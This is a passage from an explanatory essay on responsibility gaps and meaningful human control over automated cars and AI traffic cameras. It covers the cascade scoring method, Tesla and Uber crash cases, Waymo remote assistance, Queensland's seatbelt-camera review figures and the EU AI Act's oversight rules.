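- **Active responsibility:** people who design, run or use the system aren't aware, able or motivated enough to meet their obligations towards others. The operator's staff saw the shuttle pass cyclists too closely for weeks, and each assumed that reporting it was someone else's job.

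An insurance payment would help the cyclist but leave all four gaps open. A prosecution might close the culpability gap, but the shuttle could keep passing cyclists too closely. Closing the gap in active responsibility does the most for safety, because it gives someone a reason to act before anyone gets hurt.

Calvert, Johnsen and George warn that closing a responsibility gap by declaring somebody responsible may be unreasonable. They cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated car. At 100 km/h, the car travels 56 metres in 2 seconds and 722 metres in 26. A law that made drivers answerable three seconds after a warning would be fair only to the quickest of them. Crashes have already exposed this problem. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined cases in which the system failed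 and the driver did not or could not react.

### The cascade method

Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, proposed a way to check whether anyone in the chain of control meets the tracing condition. An assessor scores everyone involved on a six-point scale, from 0 to 5, for each of four aspects:

1. how far they exert operational control, such as steering and braking
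2. how far a human is involved
3. how well they can understand and use the system
4. how well they understand their moral responsibility for it

The assessor takes the highest score for each aspect, on the reasoning that one capable person is enough. Then comes the cascade. Going down the list, each aspect keeps its own score or the result from the aspect before it, whichever is lower. The last result is the score for the whole arrangement. If $s_{ik}$ is the score of person $i$ on aspect $k$, the rule amounts to:

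$$T = \min_k \max_i s_{ik}$$

In a published example, a car that either a person or its software could drive scored 5 for operational control, 4 for human involvement, 2 for understanding of the system and 2 for understanding of moral responsibility. Its final score was 2 out of 5 because the method uses the lowest of the four scores. The method's main strength is that a good score on one aspect can't make up for a poor score on another. It also uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether the step from 1 to 2 is as big as the step from 4 to 5. However, it assumes that a 3 for understanding of the system is comparable with a 3 for understanding of moral responsibility, which is harder to defend.

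The published rule for scoring operational control takes the highest score among human agents, but its example appears to credit the automated control system for its own driving. If only humans counted, every robotaxi would score 0 on the first aspect and therefore 0 overall, however well its company understood it. That would contradict the theory, which was meant to allow for human control even when no human is driving. The examples below therefore count the software's driving, but only under the first aspect.

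### A distracted driver and an empty driver's seat

In the first case, a driver using partial automation is looking at a phone. The driver accepts responsibility for a crash but thinks the car will brake for any obstacle. An engineer at the manufacturer knows exactly which obstacles the car misses, but believes the owner's manual makes every crash the driver's fault. In the second case, a robotaxi company has a safety director with the power to stop the service. All the scores are invented.

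| | Operational control | Involvement | Understanding of the system | Understanding of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partial automation** | | | | |
| Software | 4 | – | – | – |
| Driver looking at a phone | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Manufacturer's engineer | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest score | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cascade | 4 | 3 | 3 | **3** |
| **Robotaxi** | | | | |
| Software | 5 | – | – | – |
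| Passenger | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remote assistant | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety director | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Highest score | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cascade | 5 | 4 | 4 | **4** |

The robotaxi scores higher than the car with a driver in it, which is plausible if the director's scores are accurate. But the 3 for partial automation is too generous, because it combines the engineer's knowledge with the driver's sense of responsibility, and neither person has both. The earlier example of the wrongly fined driver had the same problem.

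A stricter rule would find each person's lowest score on the last three aspects and then take the best of those results:

$$T_{strict} = \max_i \min_{k \geq 2} s_{ik}$$

The driver and the engineer each have a lowest score of 1, so the arrangement drops to 1. The robotaxi keeps its 4 because the director has everything the condition requires. If the director came to believe that any crash would be the software supplier's fault, their responsibility score would drop to 1. The cascade would still give 3, but the strict rule would give 2, which is the remote assistant's result. An authority that uses the cascade should calculate both, because a large difference means that the necessary understanding is split between people.

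### What Tesla drivers said

The scores for the distracted driver were made up, but there is evidence from real drivers. Suryana used interviews with 103 people who drove Teslas with Autopilot and a test version of Full Self-Driving, known as FSD Beta. Both are partial automation systems. The interviews lasted 78 minutes on average, and 99 were usable.

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a manoeuvre near words about safety or trust, then judged whether the car had done what the driver expected. It had failed to do so in all 37 passages where drivers felt unsafe, but also in 13 of the 54 where they felt safe. Some of these drivers felt safe because they could easily take over. Others assumed the car knew better, including one who noticed it signalling differently from a human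 and thought the car was the better driver.

The link between feeling unsafe and unmet expectations comes partly from the method, because the researchers inferred both from the same remarks. The 13 exceptions are more informative. A driver can feel safe while the car does something unexpected, so a satisfied driver may not understand the system.

For the dissertation's next study, Suryana derived tests of tracing from Tesla's own instructions: keep your hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car, and accept responsibility for it. These are the numbers of drivers who mentioned each behaviour:

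| What drivers mentioned | Number |
|---|---|
| Keeping both hands on the wheel | 39 |
| Keeping one hand on the wheel | 13 |
| Hand position depending on which system was on | 16 |
| Alertness depending on which system was on | 26 |
| Readiness to intervene depending on which system was on | 28 |
| Accepting control and responsibility | 19 |

Drivers were generally more watchful with FSD Beta, which they considered riskier, than with Autopilot on motorways. One described being "hyper aware" with FSD Beta but less ready to step in with Autopilot. Several admitted resting a weight on the wheel so that the car would register them as holding it. Yet drivers knew the rules and knew they would take the blame. One expected to lose in court if they tried to blame Autopilot.

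Suryana concludes that Tesla's systems don't fully meet either condition for meaningful human control, and that giving drivers formal responsibility doesn't keep them vigilant. On the cascade, these drivers would score well for understanding their responsibility, but their ability to act on it dropped as they came to trust the car.

The numbers include only drivers who brought a subject up, so the other 80 drivers didn't necessarily reject responsibility. The participants came from Tesla interest groups on social media, and Tesla had chosen the FSD Beta users partly by their safety scores, so they were probably more careful than the average owner. The larger limitation is that Suryana considered only drivers as candidates for tracing, because Tesla makes them responsible. Somebody at Tesla might have met the condition. The study is good evidence that drivers are a weak basis for tracing,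 but it can't show that nobody could answer for these cars.

### Steering away from a motorcyclist

People may describe their own driving inaccurately, so Suryana, Ashwin George and colleagues also ran a simulator experiment. Twenty-four people from the university community in Delft, aged 23 to 36, wore virtual-reality headsets and steered a car along a rural road at a fixed 50 km/h. They had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them.

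Each person drove once without automation and eight times with it. Four of the automated drives used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the software could apply force to the steering wheel at the same time. The other four used traded control, in which a firm enough push by the driver switched the automation off for one second. Every automated drive included a silent failure, in which the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

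After each drive, participants rated the experience from 1 to 10. They rated their control about one point lower under traded control than under shared control, and their safety 1.2 points lower. They also reacted more slowly under traded control. But their sense of responsibility was only 0.3 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The researchers had predicted 15 links between the ratings and what the simulator recorded, such as steering force and reaction time, but confirmed only one. The more the driver and the software steered against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. How often drivers took over and how far they departed from the automation's planned path were meant to predict their sense of responsibility, but neither did. People who reacted later tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

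Suryana concludes that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone, but the experiment is weak support for such a general claim. With 24 participants, it could have missed modest effects. The researchers had also told participants beforehand that they were responsible for safety, which may have made their ratings more similar. Feeling responsible isn't the same as being able to answer for an outcome, since people can feel guilty about accidents they could not have prevented.

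The conclusion is still right, because two drivers could make exactly the same steering movement when one believes the car will stop by itself and the other knows it won't. A recording of the wheel couldn't distinguish them, so someone has to ask drivers questions to find out whether they understand the system. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a paper on the experiment, also notes that the experiment examined only the driver, who is one of several people who might be responsible. The others include manufacturers and regulators, and a simulator can't show what they knew.

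### Whom the law names

A legislature can make anyone liable, whether or not they had any control. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025) reports on a workshop in which 11 experts from research, industry and government assessed how well regulation was working. They agreed that drivers' control at automation levels 2 and 3 often isn't meaningful, and that some drivers don't even know which mode their car is in. They also distinguished nominal liability from real responsibility. If the law blames a person who can't fix the problem, the problem may persist.

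The experts said that existing rules were vague and that regulators interpreted them differently. They wanted safety certification to continue after a car goes on sale and to cover every software update that changes its behaviour. This also matters for tracing, because someone who understood the software before an update may not understand it afterwards. Eleven invited experts can't establish how common these failings are, but their account of drivers fits the Tesla interviews well.

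If a car runs a red light while driving itself, Britain's Automated Vehicles Act holds the authorised self-driving entity responsible. This is a company, and will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. A person in the car who could take over but isn't driving is a "user-in-charge". They can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but they are still responsible for matters such as insurance. They become responsible for the driving again if they take over, or if they ignore a request to do so until the time runs out. Takeover times vary so much that the fairness of this rule depends largely on how much time the request allows. When a journey has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator has to oversee the vehicle.

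The British regulator will be able to fine the company or suspend its authorisation. The company must also nominate a person responsible for the safety information it provides, and that person can be prosecuted if the information is false or incomplete. This requirement comes closest to meeting the tracing condition because it gives a particular person a strong reason to find out what the company knows, although the offence concerns the safety information and not the red light.

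Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires every driverless vehicle to have a technical supervisor, a technically qualified person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve a manoeuvre when it gets stuck. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle constantly. The vehicle's keeper must arrange the supervision, is liable for injuries even when not at fault, and has to buy insurance that also covers the supervisor. If the vehicle runs a red light without asking for help, the supervisor has had no decision to make. This division of labour is sensible as long as courts and newspapers don't treat the supervisor as the driver.

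In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV within 72 hours. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it creates a record that the DMV can use, for instance when deciding whether to restrict a fleet. Because the notice doesn't name anyone inside the company, a manufacturer could receive many of them without any one person having to explain them.

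### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

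McGee settled with the victims' side. The case against Tesla went to a federal jury in Miami, which decided in August 2025 that McGee was 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla has said it will appeal, so the result may still change.

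Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding and had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. This is a serious argument, since McGee would score higher than the distracted driver in the table on the cascade's first two aspects. He was controlling the car's speed and could have braked at any moment. He also accepted his share of the blame. But he didn't understand the system well, and testified that he had expected it to brake for an obstacle.

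Tesla's staff were much better placed to understand it. In 2017, after investigating the fatal 2016 crash described earlier, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Autopilot was intended mainly for motorways, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. Although Tesla's staff could not have braked the car in Key Largo, they could have prevented Autopilot from working on that road.

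The verdict therefore fits the facts about control better than blaming either side alone would have. The exact split is harder to justify, because no method can convert a driver's foot on the pedal and a company's design decision into 67% and 33% of the fault. The jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault but about three-quarters of the total damages, because the total includes punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. This is also only one verdict, and in 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over another fatal crash that the plaintiffs had blamed on Autopilot.

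The trial only partly closed the responsibility gaps. The victims got a finding of fault more than six years after the crash. They also got some of the explanation they were owed, although their lawyers had to hire an expert to recover crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find. But the verdict was against the company and didn't identify which person at Tesla understood the risk and should have acted on it, so the tracing condition remains unresolved.

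### Naming a scapegoat

Organisations looking for a responsible person may blame someone who had little control over the outcome. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the company behind it. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, for instance, prosecutors charged the test car's safety driver but not the company. Suryana cites several studies suggesting that people blame drivers of partially automated cars too much, even when the system gave the drivers little chance to react.

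Some proposals seem to invite this. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes an approach to autonomous weapons in which the human must serve, among other things, as an "accountability attractor". Anyone asked to take on that role should find out what else it involves.

Defenders of tracing can reply that a scapegoat fails their condition by definition, because naming someone who lacked the knowledge to foresee the harm leaves the gap open. This works in theory, but a company could get around the condition by sending a junior employee on a two-day course and recording that they understand the system. The condition therefore needs practical tests, such as whether the person could have delayed the launch, whether they see the incident reports, and whether anyone has ever changed the software because they asked. An authority should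 also settle who is answerable before the system goes into service, because after a crash everybody else has a motive to blame the person nearest to it.

### Shared responsibility

Looking for one responsible person may also be a mistake. A robotaxi's behaviour results from thousands of small choices by people who mostly did their jobs properly. Some philosophers, including Christian List and Philip Pettit, hold that an organisation can deliberate and act in its own right. If so, responsibility may properly belong to the company, and singling out an employee would be unfair and inaccurate.

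For some purposes this is clearly right. An injured cyclist needs compensation from someone who can afford it, and a company can pay far more than its safety director. A company can also recall a whole fleet. The tracing condition is compatible with this, since it requires at least one person and allows for many. Calvert makes a related point about weapons, criticising a framework that considers only the operator when many others influence what the weapon does.

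A company can't understand something that none of its people understand. If every engineer knows one component and nobody knows how the components interact, holding the company liable penalizes the ignorance but doesn't remove it. The sensible remedy is to create a role before launch for someone who has to know how the parts fit together. That person answers for judging the whole system fit for the road, a decision somebody makes even if nobody signs it, but doesn't have to take the blame for every line of code.

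### A mistaken picture of agency?

Soltanzadeh (2024), in *A metaphysical account of agency for technology governance*, makes a deeper objection to the theory of meaningful human control, which treats agency as a capacity that a person has whether or not they use it. Soltanzadeh proposes defining agency as impact instead. On this view, anything that affects its surroundings is an agent to some degree, whether by setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing or regulating.

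Soltanzadeh's first argument against tracing is that some decisions emerge from people and machines together and can't be traced to either. In the simulator's shared control, for example, two forces acted on one steering wheel, so it makes little sense to ask which of them determined the car's path. Soltanzadeh accepts that tracing might work for a machine that operates independently of people, though others doubt even that.

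But tracing doesn't require that one person caused the outcome alone. If two people drop a piano on a neighbour's foot, both can answer for it. In the simulator, whoever decided how hard the software should pull on the wheel could have understood what would happen when a driver pulled the other way. Soltanzadeh's list of channels also includes design and regulation, where a search for a responsible person often ends. The two views are closer than they look. They differ over the software, which may have a large impact but can't meet the cyclist and explain itself to her.

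The second, more damaging argument is that any human supervisor who can stay alert and intervene sensibly can also get tired, lose concentration or trust the machine too much. Rules that put a human in charge assume that alertness and good judgement will prevail, but the Tesla interviews suggest that on a quiet motorway they often don't.

This is a problem for the cascade if assessors score what drivers can do at their best. They could instead score what people actually do, by testing supervisors near the end of an ordinary shift as well as on the day they finish training.

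## Giving supervisors and reviewers a job they can do

Testing supervisors at the end of a shift shows how well they work, but if the result is poor, the job itself may be the cause. A city may have a reviewer check camera images before it issues fines, to protect innocent drivers. If the reviewer gets two seconds per image and a manager queries every rejection, the reviewer will approve nearly everything, and the fines will be effectively automatic.

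### What a human check needs

Suppose the reviewer is looking at a photograph of a driver who may be holding a phone. To catch a mistake, they need information that could show the software is wrong, such as a sharp picture of the driver's hand and a clear rule about what counts as holding. They also need time to look properly and the competence to recognise the software's usual errors, such as mistaking a wallet for a phone.

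Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. If they have to write a paragraph for each rejection but can approve with one click, they have less of that authority than their job description suggests. Their workload must also be light enough that they can still pay attention to the last image of the day.

Strength in one of these areas can't make up for a gap in another. An expert with perfect information but no time is little better than a novice. A supervisor in a moving car needs the same things, but may have only a second or two to use them.

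### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the tendency to stop checking a machine closely because it usually works. A related problem, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it.

In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked volunteers to fly a simulated aircraft and catch any engine faults missed by an automated system that monitored the gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all of these faults, so complacency depended on having other work as well as on trust in the system.

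Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent it. Telling a supervisor to stay alert is therefore a weak safeguard, and it becomes weaker as the automation improves because the supervisor sees fewer failures.

Rare events are hard to spot even without automation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. They were in a laboratory with nothing at stake, so the exact rates won't carry over to a roadside or an office. But they missed more tools when tools were rare, which is a good reason to doubt that someone who has looked at a thousand correct decisions in a row will notice a wrong one.

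### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system was following a test route in Tempe, Arizona. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in its 2019 report. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 100 metres away. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software predicted her path without using her earlier positions.

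The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency action, to keep false alarms from making the car brake needlessly. The warning reached the operator 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

The operator was supposed to watch the road and take over whenever the software made a mistake, but also had to check messages on a screen in the centre of the dashboard and tag events for engineers to look at later. Uber had put two people in each test car until the autumn of 2017, when it cut the crew to one. On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television programme on a phone, spent about a third of the drive looking down, and looked up about a second before the impact.

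Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving, so the two systems wouldn't interfere. That left the operator as the only backup. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least hit her at a lower speed.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against their complacency. Cameras filmed the operators at work, but managers rarely checked the recordings. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. After the crash, it put a second person back in its test cars.

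The operator bears some responsibility, since watching television broke the company's rules and many others did the same job on these routes without killing anyone. But Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would stop paying attention. It had one person watch for hours while little happened, added a screen to look at, withheld any useful warning and seldom checked whether the person was watching. A different operator might have prevented this crash, but another would probably have happened under the same arrangement.

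### Helping a robotaxi from a distance

A robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat can receive remote assistance, in which a distant human sends advice or instructions while the vehicle drives itself. For example, when a Waymo car can't determine whether a lane is closed, it sends camera views and a question to an assistant, who answers the question or suggests a path. Waymo says that its assistants don't steer or brake, and that the car's software can reject their advice.

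In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Some of them work in the Philippines. The company put the typical one-way delay at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would be a serious problem for someone steering the car remotely, but matters much less to someone answering a question about a closed lane.

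The time a car spends waiting for a free assistant can matter far more. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi business, said in 2023 that its cars received help 2–4% of the time. If 2,000 cars are on the road and each needs help 2% of the time, an average of 40 assistants will be busy, and a team of 70 can cope. If that share rises to 10% across the city, the cars will need 200 assistants.

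Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut turned off many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dead signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked an assistant to confirm. The company reported that its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests led to delays. Some cars stood still in the road and added to the congestion. A regulator should therefore ask how long cars wait when many need help for the same reason, which an average of one assistant for every 43 cars does not show.

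Assistants can also be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a stopped school bus and sent an assistant a query about whether the bus's warning signals were active. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. The request for help was justified, but the human check introduced the mistake. A safer rule might let an assistant's answer make a car more cautious around a school bus, but not clear it to pass unless the car's own sensor data supports that answer.

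### Queensland's phone and seatbelt cameras

People who review camera images have more time than Uber's operator did, but they have far more decisions to make. In July 2021, the Australian state of Queensland began using cameras to detect phone and seatbelt offences, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The company Acusensus supplies the cameras. The best public account of how people check the results is the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence*, presented to parliament in September 2025.

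In 2024 nine portable devices and cameras over 12 fixed lanes produced the following numbers:

| Stage | Number in 2024 | Who or what made the decision |
|---|---|---|
| AI assessments | 208.4 million | The software |
| Flagged assessments reviewed | 2.7 million | A person at the vendor |
| Potential offences reviewed again | 137,000 | Two people at the Queensland Revenue Office |
| Fines issued, including any later withdrawn | 114,000 | The Queensland Revenue Office |

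The first number counts assessments rather than photographs, because the software can assess the same picture once for a phone and once for a seatbelt. The software removed 98.7% of the assessments, so no one in this process checked them. The vendor's staff then dismissed about 95% of the rest. The revenue office's reviewers turned about 83% of the cases they received into fines.

These figures suggest that the human reviewers make a real difference, since the state would have issued many times more fines if it had fined everyone the software flagged. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the vendor deliberately reviews a large number of images so that people check more of the software's decisions while its accuracy improves. The revenue office also issued no fine in about one case in six, though some of those cases may have failed for reasons other than a vendor error.

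At the vendor, 19 out of 20 flags don't lead to a fine, so a tired reviewer is likely to dismiss a real offence. Most cases that reach the revenue office do end in a fine, and a tired reviewer there is likely to approve one by mistake. Mistakes at the revenue office are worse for innocent drivers, so it is sensible to have two people review cases there. But the audit doesn't establish whether the second person sees the first one's decision before making their own.

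The published figures also don't show how long each review takes. The vendor's staff review about 7,400 flagged assessments a day. At ten seconds each, that takes about 20 hours, which a few people could share. At three seconds each, one person could review them all in a day, but would probably not do it well.

The transport department also audits the software every week against human assessments and meets the vendor every quarter to discuss its performance. Software crops the images to hide irrelevant details from the vendor's staff. This protects people's privacy, but it could also remove evidence that would have cleared the driver, so somebody needs to check what it cuts off.

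An official from the audit office told a parliamentary committee that weekly audit results help train the software (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025). This is useful when the human assessors are right. If they make the same mistake as the software, such as missing a seatbelt that blends into a dark shirt, the audit will not catch it and the software may be trained on it.

### The missing assessment

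Since September 2024, the Queensland government has required its departments to assess the ethical risks of the AI systems they use. Its form for this, the Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA), covers matters such as fairness, accountability and effects on vulnerable groups. A year later, the Queensland Department of Transport and Main Roads hadn't completed a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. It had relied mainly on privacy assessments, such as its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2024). These covered some ethical matters, including discrimination and accountability, but the Queensland Audit Office concluded that the department couldn't know whether it had found all the risks. The department also had no central list of its AI systems.

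Its defenders could say that this was a paperwork problem, since the cameras came before the policy and several people check each fine. The audit office did credit the programme with a formal oversight board, named risk owners and human review. But weekly accuracy checks can't show whether the programme is checking for the right things. An ethical assessment might cover whether seat belts are harder to see on pregnant women, or what happens to people with a medical reason not to wear one.

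Members of parliament had been asking about accuracy for months. In February 2025 one of them asked the transport minister for the software's false-positive rate and the "business rules" that revenue officers use to decide whether a picture shows an offence. The minister provided neither, explaining that the department no longer held the procedures or couldn't share them, and referred the matter to the Treasurer (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice No. 81*, 2025). The same member put the questions to the Treasurer in April (Queensland Parliament, *Question on Notice*, 2025). The audit report that September did not include a false-positive rate.

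The business rules matter because some of these cases require judgement. The state also fines people for wearing a seatbelt incorrectly, so a reviewer may have to decide from a photograph taken above the windscreen whether a belt sits properly over a shoulder. The February question in the Queensland Parliament had asked the minister to justify the size of that fine. At the committee's briefing, however, one member contrasted hardship grants with traffic law, where "you are either wearing a seatbelt or you are not". When a civil liberties group asked for more openness about how Acusensus tested the devices, the department replied that it couldn't release commercially sensitive information, according to QCCL's *Letter to Department of Transport concerning camera detected seatbelt offences*.

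### What the department has done since

The department accepted the audit office's recommendations. It promised to complete a FAIRA for the cameras by 31 December 2025, although the timetable beside that promise listed April to June 2026. Both dates have passed, and neither the department nor parliament appears to have published the result.

WhichCar reported that the transport minister, Brent Mickelberg, responded to the audit by saying the programme's existing arrangements were "well-positioned to manage ethical risk". The audit office had used almost the same words, but added that the department still needed to check whether the arrangements worked.

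Parliament hasn't pursued this much in public. At the end of April 2026, the Queensland Parliament committee's page, *Consideration of Auditor-General Report 2*, listed the audit office's briefing but no evidence from the department and no committee report. The department has also promised central oversight of all its AI systems, with a deadline in the first quarter of 2027.

Acusensus announced in August that it would keep deploying the cameras (*Continuing Our Collaborative Work in Queensland to Change Behaviours and Save Lives*, 2026). It says about 15 fewer people without seatbelts died in each of the last two years than the yearly average for the previous four. The company has an interest in that comparison, which can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes. But if even part of the fall is due to the cameras, missing real offences also does harm, so an authority can't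 simply reject every doubtful image to protect innocent drivers.

### Reasons that could defeat the output

At the briefing, the committee's chair described constituents who had received seatbelt fines despite having a medical exemption. One had kept a doctor's letter in the glove box for 38 years, and police officers had always accepted it. Even a reviewer with perfect eyesight, unlimited time and full authority would have approved the fine, because the letter wasn't visible in the camera's image and nobody had stopped the car to ask.

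This reviewer lacked what Herman Veluwenkamp and Stefan Buijsman call operator contestability. Their 2025 article *Design for operator contestability* argues that people who oversee an AI system must be able to challenge its decisions if they are to be accountable for them. To do so, they need access to defeaters, which are reasons not to accept the system's output, and the authority and mental capacity to act on those reasons.

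Philosophers distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater, such as the doctor's letter, is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater, such as glare on the windscreen or a misaligned camera, is a reason to distrust the evidence for it. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman think designers have a duty to build in access to both. For the seatbelt cameras, this could mean checking each number plate against a register of exemptions and showing the reviewer the camera's recent faults.

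A box drawn around the driver's shoulder shows why the software flagged the image, but it also draws the reviewer's attention to the evidence for an offence. Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Showing the reviewer the best reason against the flag might counteract this, but that would need testing too, because reviewers may learn to ignore these reasons if they appear on every image.

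The argument is harder to apply to driving. Nobody could have read a list of defeaters in the 0.2 seconds between the alarm and the impact in Tempe. Access to reasons can still help when people have more time. Uber's engineers could have told operators that the software wasn't designed to account for pedestrians away from crossings, giving operators a reason to distrust it on that road before anyone stepped out. Designers shouldn't count a person as a safeguard if that person never has a chance to use such a reason.

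### One million invented images

An example with invented numbers shows how the software's threshold affects the reviewers' work. Suppose cameras take one million images, of which 0.5%, or 5,000, show an offence. The software catches 98% of the offences and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000 images, so reviewers receive 4,900 true flags and 9,950 false ones. Although the software classifies about 99% of all images correctly, it sends reviewers about twice as many images of innocent drivers as of guilty ones.

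If the reviewers approve 2% of the false flags, they issue 199 wrongful fines. In general, the number of wrongful fines is

$$W = N(1-p)\,f\,e$$

where $N$ is the number of images, $p$ the share that show an offence, $f$ the share of innocent images the software flags and $e$ the share of false flags that reviewers approve. For simplicity, we assume that reviewers approve all the true flags.

The next table varies the threshold and the reviewers' error rate. It also shows how long reviewers can spend on each flagged image if the authority pays for 50 hours of their time.

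| Threshold for flagging | Offenders caught | False flags | Seconds per image | Wrongful fines at 0.5% reviewer error | At 2% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 99.5%, wrongly flags 3% | 4,975 | 29,850 | 5 | 149 | 597 | 2,985 |
| Middle: catches 98%, wrongly flags 1% | 4,900 | 9,950 | 12 | 50 | 199 | 995 |
| High: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 4,500 | 995 | 33 | 5 | 20 | 100 |

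If the reviewers' error rate stays fixed, moving from the middle to the low threshold triples wrongful fines. But the error rate will probably rise, because the lower threshold leaves reviewers five seconds per image instead of twelve. If it rises from 2% to 10%, the move increases wrongful fines from 199 to 2,985. The authority would fine 2,786 more innocent people to catch 75 more offenders. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore also control the budget for reviewers, or at least have to ask the person who does.

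A second reviewer can prevent many wrongful fines, but fewer if both reviewers make the same mistakes. If each approves 2% of false flags and their mistakes are unrelated, both will approve only 0.04%, and the middle threshold will produce four wrongful fines instead of 199. However, reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same blurred images. If the second reviewer repeats half of the first's mistakes, about 100 wrongful fines remain. The benefit shrinks further if the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already approved the flag.

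An authority can measure the error rate by mixing in images that it knows to be innocent, as airports add pictures of fake weapons to the luggage scans their staff check. If reviewers approve none of 500 such images, the authority can be 95% confident that their error rate is below about 0.6%. To show that it is below 0.1%, the authority would need about 3,000 images with none approved. The images should look like the software's usual mistakes, because a driver with both hands plainly on the wheel is too easy to judge.

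The best time to do this is before any fines go out. When the state of Victoria introduced similar cameras in March 2023, it sent drivers advisory letters for the first three months, according to *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (Victorian Auditor-General's Office). A driver flagged by mistake in that period received a worrying letter instead of a fine and demerit points.

Real figures for wrongful fines are scarce. CarExpert's *State waives over 1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras* reports that Western Australia withdrew roughly 2,000 of about 53,000 seatbelt fines from its AI-assisted cameras. That is 3.8%, close to the 3.9% of fines that are wrongful in the invented example with a middle threshold and 2% reviewer error. The match is a coincidence, and the figures measure different things. Some innocent drivers pay without appealing, and an authority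 may withdraw a fine for reasons other than a review mistake.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require human oversight of some traffic systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risk and the setting.

As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The article requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and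 support.

These rules cover information, competence and authority quite well but are much vaguer about time and workload. An authority might argue that a reviewer with two seconds per image has been trained, can read the output and is free to reject it. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee anything effectively in two seconds, but the Act gives no figure that would settle the argument. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Queensland's revenue office already uses two reviewers for handheld phone cases, although it isn't clear that they work separately.

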